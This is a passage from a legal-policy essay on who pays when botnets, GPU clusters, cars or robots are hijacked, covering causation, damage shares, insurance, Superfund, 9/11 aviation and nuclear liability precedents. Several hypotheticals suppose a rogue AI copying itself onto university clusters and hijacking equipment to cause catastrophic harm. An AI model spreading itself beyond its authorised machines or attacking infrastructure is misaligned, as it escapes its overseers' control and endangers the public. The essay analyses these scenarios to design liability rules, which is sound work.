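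Owner liability makes the excuse that an intruder did it less useful in a civil case. If the port had sued Caffrey under a strict version of Buterin's rule, he would have had to pay whether he or an intruder launched the attack. Under a negligence rule, he could still have escaped liability by claiming that the intruder used a secret flaw. A court could reasonably have asked for evidence of that claim, such as a record of installed updates. The port would only have had to show that its own account was more likely than not, whereas the prosecution in his criminal trial had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

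AI gives guilty people a new version of the hijacking excuse. Someone who orders an agent to attack a hospital can claim that the agent acted on its own initiative, or that another AI had taken it over. Investigators could settle the matter by checking the instructions the agent received, but only if someone had kept a record of them.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Operators know far more than their victims about how an intruder got in. If an operator's logs are missing, a court could presume that it was careless and require it to prove otherwise. The EU's Product Liability Directive already treats manufacturers that withhold evidence similarly. Plaintiffs should still have to show that the operator's equipment took part, since otherwise they could sue any operator with missing logs.

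This presumption would suit the operator of a GPU cluster, which normally records who logs in, but it would be a bad rule for households. A home router keeps few records, so a family that wanted to protect itself would have to log what everybody in the house does online, including guests. Small employers would have a legal reason to monitor their staff. An intruder could steal the logs, which could reveal visits to medical or political websites. A legislature could avoid most of these problems by applying the presumption only to large operators, and only to records of administrator logins and software changes.

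An intruder with administrator control can also delete the logs, which would make a careful operator look careless. Operators can guard against this by copying each entry to a separate machine that does not let anyone alter old entries. The presumption should not apply to an operator that has done this, even if the intruder destroys both copies.

A firm that keeps logs may still conceal a break-in recorded in them. Suppose the firm would owe $200,000 for the break-in, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else will trace the attack to the firm. Staying silent then costs an expected $20,000. Halving the bill for firms that come forward, as AT&T did for customers who noticed phone fraud first, would still leave $100,000 to pay. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the law would have to charge a firm more than $1 million for a concealed break-in, or raise the chance of tracing it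 above 50 per cent. Better records at internet providers would make tracing more likely, but would also mean more surveillance of their customers.

### When no single device made a difference

Suppose an attacker uses 100,000 devices when 60,000 would have been enough. Under the usual "but for" test of causation, no owner is a cause, as in the ambulance attack, because the other 99,999 devices would have been enough. Had the attacker used exactly 60,000, every owner would have been a cause, because the loss of any one device would have stopped the attack. It would be absurd if adding 40,000 spare devices freed every owner from liability.

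In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered a similar puzzle, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. It thought each person's involvement was a cause. The dispute was about businesses insured against the effects of disease within a certain distance, usually 25 miles. Their insurers argued that the government would have imposed the Covid-19 restrictions even without the local infections. The court held that every infection in the country by the date of the restrictions was an equally effective cause of them, so it rejected this argument.

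The UK Supreme Court was interpreting contracts, and it said that whether one of 200,000 events counts as a cause depends on the context. It quoted the legal scholar Richard Wright, who argues that a teaspoon of water added to a flood does contribute to it. He thinks people hesitate to blame whoever added it because the amount is trivial, which is a judgement about responsibility rather than causation. The court did not accept that causation is purely factual, but Wright's distinction is useful for botnets. A camera that sent traffic contributed to the attack, but whether its owner should pay for such a small contribution is a separate decision.

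American authorities offer two replacements for the usual test. Under the first, courts consider whether the defendants' combined conduct was a "but for" cause of the harm. Under the second, from the Restatement, they consider whether the defendant's conduct belongs to a group of causes that was more than sufficient to cause the harm. The Restatement's example is three people leaning on a car that any two of them could have pushed off a cliff.

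The combined test and the Restatement's approach can give different results when some owners were careful. Suppose 70,000 of the devices belonged to careful owners and 30,000 to careless ones, and the attack would have succeeded without the careless owners' devices. No one is then liable under the combined test. But the 30,000 careless owners' devices and 30,000 of the others would together have been enough for the attack, so the careless owners can be liable under the Restatement's approach. The Restatement's result is better because careless owners should not escape liability just because the attacker also hijacked other people's devices.

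### Dividing $10 million

If the attack causes a loss of $10 million, dividing it equally among the 100,000 devices makes owners liable for $100 per device. But suppose 1,000 of the devices are servers that sent half the traffic and the other 99,000 are cameras. Dividing the loss by traffic would make owners liable for $5,000 per server and about $50 per camera.

Dividing the damages by traffic is fairer than dividing them equally, and the total is easier to establish because the victim can measure the traffic that arrived. Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru had between 1 and 4 million devices, so an equal share of $10 million could be anywhere from $2.50 to $10. But courts should be wary of estimating each owner's part from the speed of the connection, as Heverly suggests. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* equates 12 terabits per second with about 56,000 typical American home connections, or 214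 megabits per second each. The September 2025 attack peaked at 22.2 terabits per second, an average of only 55 megabits per second for each address, so an estimate based on capacity could make a household's share about four times too large.

None of this matters if a share costs more to claim than it is worth. Suppose identifying one owner and winning a simple case costs $2,000, which is probably optimistic. It would then be worth suing a server's owner for $5,000, but not a household for $50. The total loss would have to reach about $400 million before the share for a household's camera covered the cost of claiming it. At $4 billion, that share would be $20,000, more than many households could pay. Lawsuits for proportional shares therefore work against households only in a fairly narrow range of disasters.

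The table compares four methods. It assumes that every owner was careless and has one device, and that the victim can trace half the servers. A contested claim for the whole loss costs $500,000.

| Method | Camera's owner | Server's owner | Victim's recovery after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $100 | $100 | Nothing |
| Shares by traffic | $50 | $5,000 | $1.5 million |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | $9.5 million, if one owner can pay |
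| Early settlement, small contributors exempt | Nothing | $7,500 | $3.5 million |

Joint and several liability is best for the victim but could be disastrous for the owner who gets sued. An owner who paid the whole $10 million could seek $5,000 from each of the other 499 traceable server owners. After costs of $2,000 per claim, the owner would recover about $1.5 million and still be out $8.5 million for a server that accounted for $5,000 of the loss. Heverly also expects each defendant to use the addresses in the log to bring in others, who would do the same, until the case became unmanageable. Some states restrict the rule. In Texas, for example, a defendant normally owes the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the responsibility, which no owner of a hijacked server in a botnet would.

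The rule makes more sense for a few large clusters. Suppose a rogue AI has copies of itself on five universities' clusters, and any one copy could have directed the attack. Each operator's lapse was enough to cause the whole harm, and each operator can find the other four and recover their shares. If each operator owed only a proportional share, the AI would reduce every operator's bill by copying itself to more clusters. With 100 clusters, each operator would owe 1 per cent of the damages for an equally dangerous lapse.

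### One offender among thousands

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court had to divide a loss among people who had never met. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, including two of a woman known in court as Amy. She sought nearly $3.4 million for the income she had lost and the treatment she needed because thousands of people were viewing and sharing images of her. A trial court awarded her nothing because nobody could show which losses Paroline had caused, but an appeals court held him liable for the full amount.

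The Supreme Court rejected both results. It thought denying a remedy to people hurt by many wrongdoers, while allowing one to people hurt by a single wrongdoer, would be perverse. But it also thought it too severe to make one man pay for the acts of thousands when he had no realistic way to recover their shares. And if Amy collected everything from a few wealthy offenders, the rest might go on thinking that their crimes had no victim. Paroline therefore had to pay an amount that reflected his "relative role", which was more than a token but far less than the whole.

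The U.S. Supreme Court refused to give a formula but suggested that judges consider the estimated number of offenders, how many were likely to be caught, and whether the defendant had passed the images on. For a botnet, the last factor would justify charging more for a server that infected other machines than for one that only sent traffic. The first two factors can lead to very different shares. Dividing the $10 million by traffic among everyone who took part gives $5,000 for each server. Dividing it among only the 500 server owners the victim can trace gives $20,000. The higher figure compensates the victim, but it makes each of those owners also pay part of the shares of participants who will never be found.

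If liability for the whole loss is too harsh for Paroline, who knowingly broke the law, it is hard to defend for someone who forgot to change a password, although the court did distinguish criminal restitution from ordinary tort law. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the statute gave judges no workable way to calculate a share. In 2018 Congress made the calculation less important by setting a minimum of $3,000 per offender and letting victims instead take a single payment of $35,000 from a fund that offenders pay into.

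### Market shares and contaminated land

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women usually could not tell which company had made the drug. The Supreme Court of California let them sue several manufacturers and made each one liable according to its share of the market. Heverly thinks this approach fits botnets badly, because the owners of hijacked machines belong to no common industry. The cases also differ because the court in *Sindell* didn't know which manufacturer's product had injured each woman, whereas every device in a botnet contributed to the same attack.

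The idea could work better against manufacturers. Suppose the attacker used a flaw that three brands of camera share, and no one can tell from the logs which brands were hijacked. If the companies sold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the vulnerable cameras, a court could charge them $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. The victim would have three defendants to sue instead of 100,000.

American law on contaminated land is closer to Buterin's rule. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the current owner of a polluted site may have to pay for the clean-up even if someone else dumped the waste. An owner can avoid liability by proving that a stranger alone caused the pollution and that the owner took due care, including precautions against foreseeable acts by strangers. Liability is normally joint and several, but a court can divide it if there is a reasonable basis.

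The US Supreme Court accepted a fairly rough basis for dividing liability in *Burlington Northern* (2009). Two railways had owned part of a site where a company stored farm chemicals. The trial judge multiplied their share of the land (19 per cent) by their share of the time (45 per cent) and the share of the pollution that came from chemicals found on their part (two thirds). This gave about 6 per cent, which the judge increased by half to allow for error. A court could add a similar margin to an estimate of botnet traffic instead of measuring every packet.

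The government can also settle early with anyone who contributed only a little waste of low toxicity. These parties pay their share, often with a premium in case the clean-up costs more than expected, and other polluters cannot then sue them for more. Since 2002 the law has exempted most parties who contributed a tiny amount, generally less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid waste. A polluter who sues an exempt party for a share of the clean-up costs has to pay that party's legal costs.

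The last row of the table applies this model to the botnet. Camera owners are exempt, and a public agency offers each traceable server owner a settlement of $5,000 plus a 50 per cent premium. Each settlement costs $500 to administer. Nobody faces ruin, and the victim recovers more than it would from separate lawsuits that divided the damages by traffic, though still only about a third of its loss.

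### Penalties, thresholds and levies

A fixed penalty for each unsecured device avoids the whole calculation. An authority could impose it before any attack, which the research on gun storage suggests is more effective. In the earlier example, securing a camera took $10 worth of an owner's time each year. If the authority finds one in ten unsecured cameras each year, the penalty has to exceed $100 to make securing a camera worthwhile. If it finds one in fifty, the penalty has to exceed $500, the sum that Knake's junk-fax model would suggest.

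However, the authority has to try factory passwords on people's devices to find out which ones still use them. Japan changed its law to let a research institute do this. A penalty also doesn't compensate victims unless the law directs the money to them, and it would be unfair to an owner who had no warning and could not have recognised the weakness.

A minimum threshold would excuse small contributors and limit lawsuits to owners worth suing. With a $10 million loss and a cost of $2,000 per claim, nobody responsible for less than 0.02 per cent of the traffic is worth suing. Heverly's lowest figure, 5 per cent, is so much higher that an owner would need 100 of the servers in the example to reach it. A percentage threshold would also make fewer owners liable in bigger attacks, which is the wrong result for a law about catastrophes. A hosting firm that sends 100 gigabits per second supplies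 20 per cent of a 500-gigabit attack but only 0.3 per cent of one the size of Aisuru's record, 29.7 terabits per second. A threshold in gigabits per second would avoid this, as long as the law counts all of an owner's machines together.

The victims could instead claim from a fund financed by a levy on connected devices. A $1 charge on 100 million devices sold in a year would raise $100 million. Victims would have to prove their loss and the attack, but not who owned which camera, so the fund could pay even when the provider had deleted its records. A flat charge would give nobody a reason to be careful. The charge could vary with the design, for example 20 cents for a camera with automatic updates and a unique password and $5 for one without, but that would influence manufacturers and buyers more than people who already own a camera.

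The Superfund has used taxes on chemicals and oil to clean up sites where nobody else could pay. Congress let those taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and restored them only in 2021 and 2022, so such a fund can run short for political reasons. It can also be too small, since $100 million would cover ten attacks like the one in the example but only a twentieth of the $2 billion catastrophe that a rogue AI might cause from one firm's GPU cluster.

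## Finding the money when the harm is catastrophic

A court cannot collect money an owner does not have, even if it identifies the right owner and calculates a fair share of the damages. This is a serious problem for Buterin's rule because owners owe nothing until a catastrophe happens, and the damages are then likely to exceed almost any owner's wealth.

### An owner with $1 million

Suppose a small research company has $1 million in assets, including a cluster of GPUs. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a rogue AI takes over the cluster and causes $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. But the company cannot lose more than $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $100 a year. It will therefore take too little care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

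Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the standard model. An owner spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident would cause harm *h*, society does best when the owner minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, an owner whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Shavell proves that an owner with few enough assets takes no care, and that richer owners take more. As in the earlier example of a firm with $3 million, a negligence rule can be the stronger incentive for owners who could not pay the full damages, though not for the poorest.

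To apply this to the cluster, suppose every $6,900 a year spent on security halves the chance of a catastrophe. Society would then want the company to spend about $23,000 a year, which would reduce the chance to about 1 in 100,000. Owners would actually spend the following amounts:

| Owner's assets | Yearly spending under strict liability | Yearly spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | $0 |
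| $200 million | $6,900 | $6,900 |
| $500 million | $16,100 | $23,000 |
| $1 billion | $23,000 | $23,000 |

Under strict liability, spending on security isn't worthwhile for an owner with less than about $100 million. Under negligence, owners take full care once they have about $370 million. Negligence is still the better incentive for mid-sized owners, but neither standard gives a small company an incentive to spend.

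The company also has too little reason to ask whether it should own the cluster at all. If it earns $20,000 a year from the cluster, it will keep the cluster even though the expected harm is five times as large. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Rich companies can make themselves judgment-proof by putting risky equipment in a subsidiary that owns little else. Property developers routinely use such subsidiaries. The group that leased the World Trade Center in 2001 held the leases through companies with no other assets, according to *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath* (Barry and Kwarta, 2019). A judge later observed that the group would have owed its landlord nothing if it had defaulted. A law on hijacked clusters would therefore have to make parent companies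 liable too.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would let the research company pay a premium it might be able to afford instead of a $1 billion bill it could never pay. But the company has no reason to buy it, because full cover at a fair price would cost $100,000 a year, and 99.9 per cent of that would pay for damages the company would otherwise leave unpaid. Lawmakers would have to make insurance compulsory, as they do for cars.

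The effect of insurance on security depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful the company is. If it can, it will charge $100,000 to a company that does nothing and about $10,000 to one that spends $23,000 on security. Being careful then costs about $33,000 in total, compared with $100,000 for doing nothing, so the company takes as much care as society wants.

If the insurer can't tell whether the company has secured its equipment, it charges the same premium either way, so the company gains nothing by spending on security. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can then reduce care. The research company was taking no care anyway, so it has none to reduce. But an owner with $500 million would have spent at least $16,100 on security to protect its own money, and full insurance would remove that incentive.

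A lawmaker could instead allow only owners with substantial assets to run dangerous equipment. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this policy with compulsory insurance. In one example, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100, and people gain either 5 or 15 from it. The expected harm is 10, so only those who gain 15 should take part. Requiring assets of 50 keeps out the people who gain 5, but also anyone who gains 15 and has less than 50. Full insurance costs 10, so if it is required instead, everyone who gains 15 and can afford the premium can take part.

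An asset requirement for GPU clusters would also exclude small firms and many universities and leave the computing to the largest companies, which is again the opposite of what Buterin wants. But Shavell shows that an asset requirement can be better than compulsory insurance if insurers cannot observe how careful owners are, because it does not weaken the incentive of qualifying owners to be careful.

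Insurers can observe some security measures by scanning a company's systems from outside. They can ask about others, such as whether staff need a second form of identification to log in, but the answers are harder to check. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, because the customer had said it used this protection but had it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Under a compulsory scheme, the insurer should have to pay the victims first and then pursue the owner, so that the victims don't suffer for the owner's lie.

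Setting the premium is harder still. Car insurers can study millions of past crashes, but no AI has yet caused a catastrophe with hijacked equipment. If one insurer estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, their premiums will differ by a factor of ten. Many policyholders may also claim at once, because a single software flaw can expose thousands of them. Insurers worldwide collected roughly $15 billion a year in cyber premiums in the mid-2020s, so an event that caused $100 billion of insured damage would use up more than six years of that income.

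### What existing policies leave out

Cyber insurers have responded to this danger by excluding some of the largest losses. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The requirement has applied to new and renewed standalone cyber policies since 31 March 2023. Insurers had good reason to want clearer wording. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion to NotPetya, malware that Western governments blamed on Russia. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that an older exclusion for warlike acts in Merck's property insurance did not apply.

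The Lloyd's exclusion should not apply to an attack by a rogue AI that acts for no government. But if a state launched the AI and then lost control of it, the insurer and the owner could argue for years about whether the attack was state-backed.

Other exclusions could matter more. Many cyber policies do not cover failures of the power grid or the internet itself, and some insurers limit what they pay for an event that affects many customers at once. Cyber policies also commonly exclude bodily injury, which companies usually insure under a general liability policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause to those policies that excludes injuries arising from generative AI. An owner with both kinds of policy might therefore have no cover for the deaths of the ambulance patients if an AI hijacked its equipment.

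Requiring owners to have cyber insurance would therefore achieve little unless the law also specified what the policy must cover. The government would probably have to share the largest losses too. The United States has agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism since 2002, when insurers were withdrawing cover after the September 11 attacks.

### Charging owners for smaller harms

Lawmakers could also make owners liable for smaller incidents, whose damages they can afford to pay. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that an AI hijacks the research company's cluster and does $200,000 of damage. The company would expect to pay $2,000 a year, twenty times what it expects to pay for a catastrophe. Removing the word "catastrophically" from Buterin's proposal would therefore give this company more reason to secure its cluster than any increase in the damages for a catastrophe would.

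Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that liability is well suited to AI because it works even when experts disagree about the danger. Regulators have to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, whereas courts respond to injuries that have already happened. This is a good argument for harms that happen fairly often, but the first lawsuit over a catastrophe comes too late to give anyone a reason to prevent the first one.

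In earlier work, Weil proposed punitive damages against AI developers to deal with this. When a system causes a harm its developer can pay for, but the same kind of failure might have caused a harm too large to insure, the court would add a charge for the larger risk. The charge equals the expected uninsurable harm divided by the probability of the smaller, payable harm. For the research company, that is roughly $100,000 divided by 0.01, or $10 million for each smaller incident.

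A large cloud company could pay $10 million. The research company would lose everything it has, so it would expect to pay about $10,000 a year. This is a tenth of the expected harm from a catastrophe but a hundred times the company's expected loss under Buterin's rule. A $4,000 precaution that halved both risks would save the company about $5,000 a year instead of $50, so the company would buy it.

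American courts probably wouldn't award such a sum without a new statute. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and a missed update is usually neither. The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and $10 million would be fifty times the $200,000 in compensation.

Weil's reasoning also fits some owners better than others. If an AI takes control of a GPU cluster and does minor damage, that is good evidence that a worse incident could happen there. A criminal using a hijacked camera to send spam is much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. Lawmakers should therefore limit the extra charge to incidents in which an AI gains control of equipment that could run copies of the AI or do serious physical harm.

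When a near miss injures nobody, no victim can sue. The state could collect a penalty instead, but that would give owners a strong reason to hide break-ins. In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a safety rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. A law on hijacked clusters could similarly penalise only the near misses that owners fail to report.

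### Airlines after September 11

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used airlines' planes to kill thousands of people on the ground, so the lawsuits against the airlines closely resemble the claims that Buterin's rule would create. A law signed eleven days after the attacks limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover. It also set up a government fund for the injured and the families of those killed.

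The airlines accepted that they owed a duty of care to their passengers but denied owing one to people on the ground. The federal trial court in Manhattan disagreed in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003). The judge reasoned that the airlines and their security companies controlled who boarded and what passengers carried, so they were best placed to prevent a hijacking. The screening that protected passengers would also protect people below.

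The airlines argued that nobody could have foreseen the attacks, because terrorists had never used a hijacked airliner to destroy a building. The judge replied that an airline could foresee that a hijacked plane might crash, and that it did not have to foresee exactly how. He distinguished the airlines from the makers of the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing, who had no control over who bought it and turned it into a bomb.

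The operator of a GPU cluster is more like an airline than a fertiliser company, because it controls who can log in. It could not easily escape a duty by arguing that no AI had ever caused that particular kind of catastrophe. But the judge had heard no evidence yet, and decided only that the airlines owed a duty, not that they had been careless.

A later ruling limited that duty. Two of the hijackers began their journey in Portland, Maine, where United and other airlines had agreed to share responsibility for a security checkpoint. They then hijacked an American Airlines flight, whose crash led to the collapse of 7 World Trade Center. In 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that United owed no duty to that building's owner. A university that shares a login system with a hijacked cluster elsewhere could make a similar argument.

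The limit on damages may have helped the victims establish a duty, since the judge cited it as a reason not to fear unlimited liability. The limit also encouraged the victims to sue more companies. Barry and Kwarta, who represented American Airlines, report that the claims approached $30 billion and that plaintiffs sued more than thirty aviation companies to reach more insurance money.

Those who sued the airlines over property losses from the September 11 attacks recovered much less than they claimed. In 2010 the court approved a settlement of $1.2 billion for property claims worth $4.4 billion. In 2017 the World Trade Center's leaseholder accepted about $95 million for a claim of $13.7 billion, having already received $4.1 billion from its own insurers. No jury decided whether the airlines had been negligent.

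About 98.5 per cent of eligible claimants gave up the right to sue the airlines in order to use the government fund. By the time it closed in 2004, the fund had made 5,560 awards worth about $7.05 billion, an average of about $1.3 million. It paid people faster and with less risk than a lawsuit would have. But the money came from taxpayers, so the fund gave the airlines no reason to improve security.

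Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance after the September 11 attacks, when it was too late for them to buy less. A permanent law with the same limit would encourage owners to buy as little insurance as possible, unless it also set a minimum. In states that do not let insurers pay punitive damages, such a limit would also rule out the punitive damages Weil proposes. The judge ruled them out for the New York crashes in 2007 because the airlines owed nothing beyond their insurance and New York is one of those states.

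International law has a milder rule for hijackings. Under the Rome Convention of 1952, the operator of a foreign aircraft is strictly liable for damage on the ground, up to a limit. But if someone has taken the aircraft without permission, the operator can avoid liability by proving it took due care to prevent this. About 50 countries have joined the convention, but the United States has not.

A stricter treaty has not taken effect in the seventeen years since its adoption. Under the *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009), drawn up at ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, the operator of a hijacked aircraft would pay for harm on the ground even if it had been careful. Its liability would be capped at an amount that rises with the aircraft's weight, from 750,000 to 700 million special drawing rights, an international unit worth somewhat more than a dollar. An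 ICAO compensation fund would cover further losses, up to its own limit. To take effect, the treaty needs ratification by 35 countries whose airports together handle at least 750 million departing passengers a year.

### The nuclear industry's shared bill

The Price-Anderson Act makes American nuclear companies share the cost of an accident that no one of them could easily pay for alone. Each large nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, this makes about $16 billion available. The companies' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

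This arrangement gives every company a financial interest in the safety of the others. If 200 operators of large GPU clusters each agreed to contribute up to $50 million after a catastrophe at any of them, they could raise $10 billion. They would also have a reason to exclude any member that refused to secure its machines. But a company can build a cluster without telling anyone, whereas a reactor needs a licence and is hard to hide. A rogue AI could also hijack many members' clusters at once, leaving some members unable to contribute.

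European nuclear law is useful for deciding when operators should pay. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, a nuclear operator is liable regardless of fault. War and insurrection can excuse the operator, but sabotage by a criminal or terrorist does not. A law on GPU clusters could likewise hold an operator liable even if an AI had broken in.

Removing the limit on liability does not by itself provide more money for compensation. Japanese law made TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit for the 2011 disaster. But it had required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for the plant. Compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and TEPCO could keep paying only because the government supported it.

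### Inspections before a disaster

As Dean Ball argued, even an owner with enough money may ignore such a remote risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, a manager who runs a cluster for ten years has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing one. Many households similarly buy flood insurance after a flood and drop it a few years later when there hasn't been another. A manager is more likely to notice an insurance premium, because it is due every year.

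Inspections can have the same effect. A fine for carelessness, like those under NIS2, can be a better incentive than one imposed after a disaster, even if it is small enough for the research company to pay. Suppose an inspector visits each cluster once every four years on average and can fine the owner $100,000 for poor security. The research company would expect to pay $25,000 a year in fines if it did nothing, so spending $23,000 on security would be worthwhile. If each visit cost $10,000, inspections would cost $2,500 a year per cluster. The inspections and the company's security spending would together prevent about $90,000 of expected harm a year.

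This would do far more for the research company's security than the threat of liability for a catastrophe. But as Shavell points out, inspections work only as well as the regulator's rules, which can go out of date like a safe harbour's checklist. It would therefore be sensible to keep liability as well, so that owners who can pay have a reason to take precautions the inspectors have missed.

Like a negligence rule, inspections give owners no reason to give up equipment whose remaining risk outweighs its value. Compulsory insurance would solve this by charging the research company for the roughly $10,000 of expected harm that remains each year.

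Insurers could carry out some of the inspections, which would reduce the need for the central authority that Buterin distrusts. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, sold inspections and insurance together. An insurer that might have to pay for harm done with a hijacked cluster would have a similar reason to send a qualified inspector.

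## Extending the rule to vehicles, robots, drones and industrial controllers

A hijacked camera harms people only through some other system, such as the ambulance service's computers. A hijacked car, robot or water pump can injure them directly, which removes several of the obstacles the patients' families would face. If a hijacked van breaks a pedestrian's leg, the rule against damages for purely economic loss does not apply. Because only one van hit the pedestrian, the court does not have to divide responsibility as it would for an attack by 50,000 devices. The pedestrian can also trace the van's owner through its number plate, and the owner usually has insurance.

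But Buterin's rule covers only catastrophes, and one hijacked van would not cause one. An AI would probably have to take over thousands of cars or household robots at once to do that. In most known cases where such a mass takeover was possible, the weakness was in the manufacturer's design or servers, and the owners could do nothing about it.

### Cars and their makers' servers

In a 2015 demonstration that injured nobody, security researchers broke into a Jeep Cherokee through its media system and took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator (gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*). Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). The company could have separated the media system from the driving controls, which the car's owner had no way to do.

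A growing share of the flaws in automotive software is found outside the car, in apps, websites and cloud services. A flaw in one of these can expose every car that connects to it. The article by gHale describes a Swedish study of 413 flaws reported between 2022 and 2024, which found that this share had nearly tripled since the previous decade. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes how he and Shubham Shah found a weakness in Subaru's online service in November 2024 that would have let them start, stop, unlock and locate any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan.

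Two years later the same thing happened on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* (2026) reports that two researchers could unlock and start every connected car from two manufacturers across several regions. The manufacturers have fixed the flaws. Shah (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* that he began looking because he owned one of the cars and doubted that its online service was secure, which few owners could check for themselves.

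Unlocking and starting a car is much less dangerous than steering it, and neither of these later cases involved control of the brakes. An AI that stopped a million cars from starting would still do serious harm, because nurses and ambulance crews drive to work.

If an AI hijacks a manufacturer's server and uses it to take over cars, Buterin's wording could make the manufacturer liable as the server's owner or operator. The wording also covers the cars' owners, since the AI takes over their cars too. A statute should assign liability to the manufacturer when an intruder reaches a product through the manufacturer's server.

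Sometimes the owner has to install the fix. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* describes a device that dealers, mostly in Southern California, have fitted to at least 2.2 million cars. All the devices relied on the same secret key, so an attacker within about five yards could unlock the doors or stop the engine from starting. The manufacturer, Acrisure, released a fix in July 2026, but each owner has to install it with an app. Many owners don't know they have the device, because it stays active even if the buyer declined to pay for it. The dealers know which cars they fitted it to, so they could at least write to the original buyers.

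UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for cybersecurity. Authorities approve a new model only if its maker has a system for managing cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life. The system must cover risks from suppliers and the maker's own servers, and the maker must be able to detect and respond to attacks. This is sensible because a modern car runs on about 100 million lines of code and could contain hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities, according to *Engineering data-driven solutions for future mobility* (2022). But the regulation does not provide compensation for crash victims, and the United States does not apply it.

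### Who pays when a self-driving car is hijacked

Britain has a good model for compensating victims. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays when a self-driving car causes an accident, without anyone having to prove fault. The owner pays if the car is one of the few that need no insurance, such as some owned by public bodies. Keoghs' *Driverless Vehicles and Product Liability* explains that the insurer then has two years to recover the money from whoever was responsible. After a hijacking, the responsible party could be the manufacturer.

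The owner's carelessness can affect who finally bears the loss. Section 4 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lets a policy limit or exclude cover for an insured person's own injuries if that person failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if the car would be unsafe without it. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian in full, but can recover the money from the careless person to the extent that the policy allows.

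Suppose an owner ignores such an update and an AI uses the flaw to drive the car into a cyclist, who is awarded £600,000. The insurer pays the cyclist in full. If the policy lets the insurer recover the full amount from the owner, but the owner has only £40,000, the insurer collects that and loses the rest. The owner therefore has a reason to install the update, and the cyclist's compensation does not depend on the owner's ability to pay.

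The government expected this to be rare. Pinsent Masons quotes a letter from the minister Baroness Sugg, who predicted that the "overwhelming majority" of updates would install without any action by the owner. If she is right, the clause will seldom give owners a reason to act, and would matter mainly for those who had blocked the updates or kept the car offline.

In Germany, the keeper of an autonomous vehicle must maintain the systems that let it drive itself and make sure that a technical supervisor, who can switch it off remotely, is available. The manufacturer must show the authorities that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack for as long as it is in use. If the manufacturer learns of tampering, it must report this immediately and take action. The keeper is strictly liable for crashes, as with ordinary cars.

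German and British law might treat victims better if the hijacker is an AI than if it is a person. The German section that makes a thief liable instead of a careful keeper refers to "someone" who uses the vehicle. A court could decide that an AI is not someone, and the keeper would then remain strictly liable. The British Act, as Parliament passed it, treats a car as driving itself only if no "individual" is controlling it. If a criminal steers the car from a laptop, the insurer could argue that the Act does not apply and that the victim must rely on ordinary motor insurance law. That argument fails if an AI is steering. Neither legislature seems to have intended this difference, and it would be better to cover both kinds of hijacker explicitly.

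The British model also depends on insurers staying solvent after an attack. Suppose an AI takes over a million cars of one model and crashes 1 per cent of them, with an average claim of $200,000. Insurers would owe $2 billion for one day's crashes. They normally rely on crashes being independent, which these would not be. They could try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it might not be able to pay.

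### Household robots

Household robots have weaker motors than cars but often worse security. In May 2026 Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the security researcher Andreas Makris could locate more than 11,000 robotic lawnmowers made by Yarbo, watch through their cameras and drive them. To show the danger, a journalist let Makris run him over with one. According to TechSpot, Makris could restart a mower while its owner was using the emergency stop.

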